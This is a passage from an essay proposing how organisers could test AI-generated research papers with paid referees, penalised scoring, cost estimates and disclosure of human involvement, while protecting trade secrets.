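Five sets of 80 papers with three reviews each would need up to 1,200 reviews, more than four times as many as FARS's volunteers wrote. No workshop could handle that many, so the organisers would need paid referees who had agreed to take part. The organisers could begin with 20 of the random papers. If referees rejected all 20, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate would be 0% to 17%, and the organisers could stop after 60 reviews.

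Scoring could discourage weak submissions too. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, a wrong proof could score below zero while a blank answer scored zero, so the score took the referee's time into account. In the study, the system could likewise decline to pick a paper from a weak group and could lose points for picking a bad one.

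The cost is substantial but not prohibitive. At Clune's estimate of $140 per paper, 400 papers would cost $56,000. At FARS's $1,120, they would cost $448,000, about 3% of what Autoscience raised in its 2026 funding round. Paying referees would add to either total.

Companies may also object that full disclosure would give away trade secrets. That concern is reasonable for prompts and code, but the number of drafts, the hours people worked and the name of whoever wrote the rebuttal reveal almost nothing about how a system works. The company behind *Closing the empirical loop* keeps its workflows and algorithms proprietary, yet it published the data and code supporting its findings and described how people limited the topics and launched the experiment. Organisers could handle prompts and logs as NeurIPS already handles submitted code, which referees must keep strictly confidential and may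 use only for the review.
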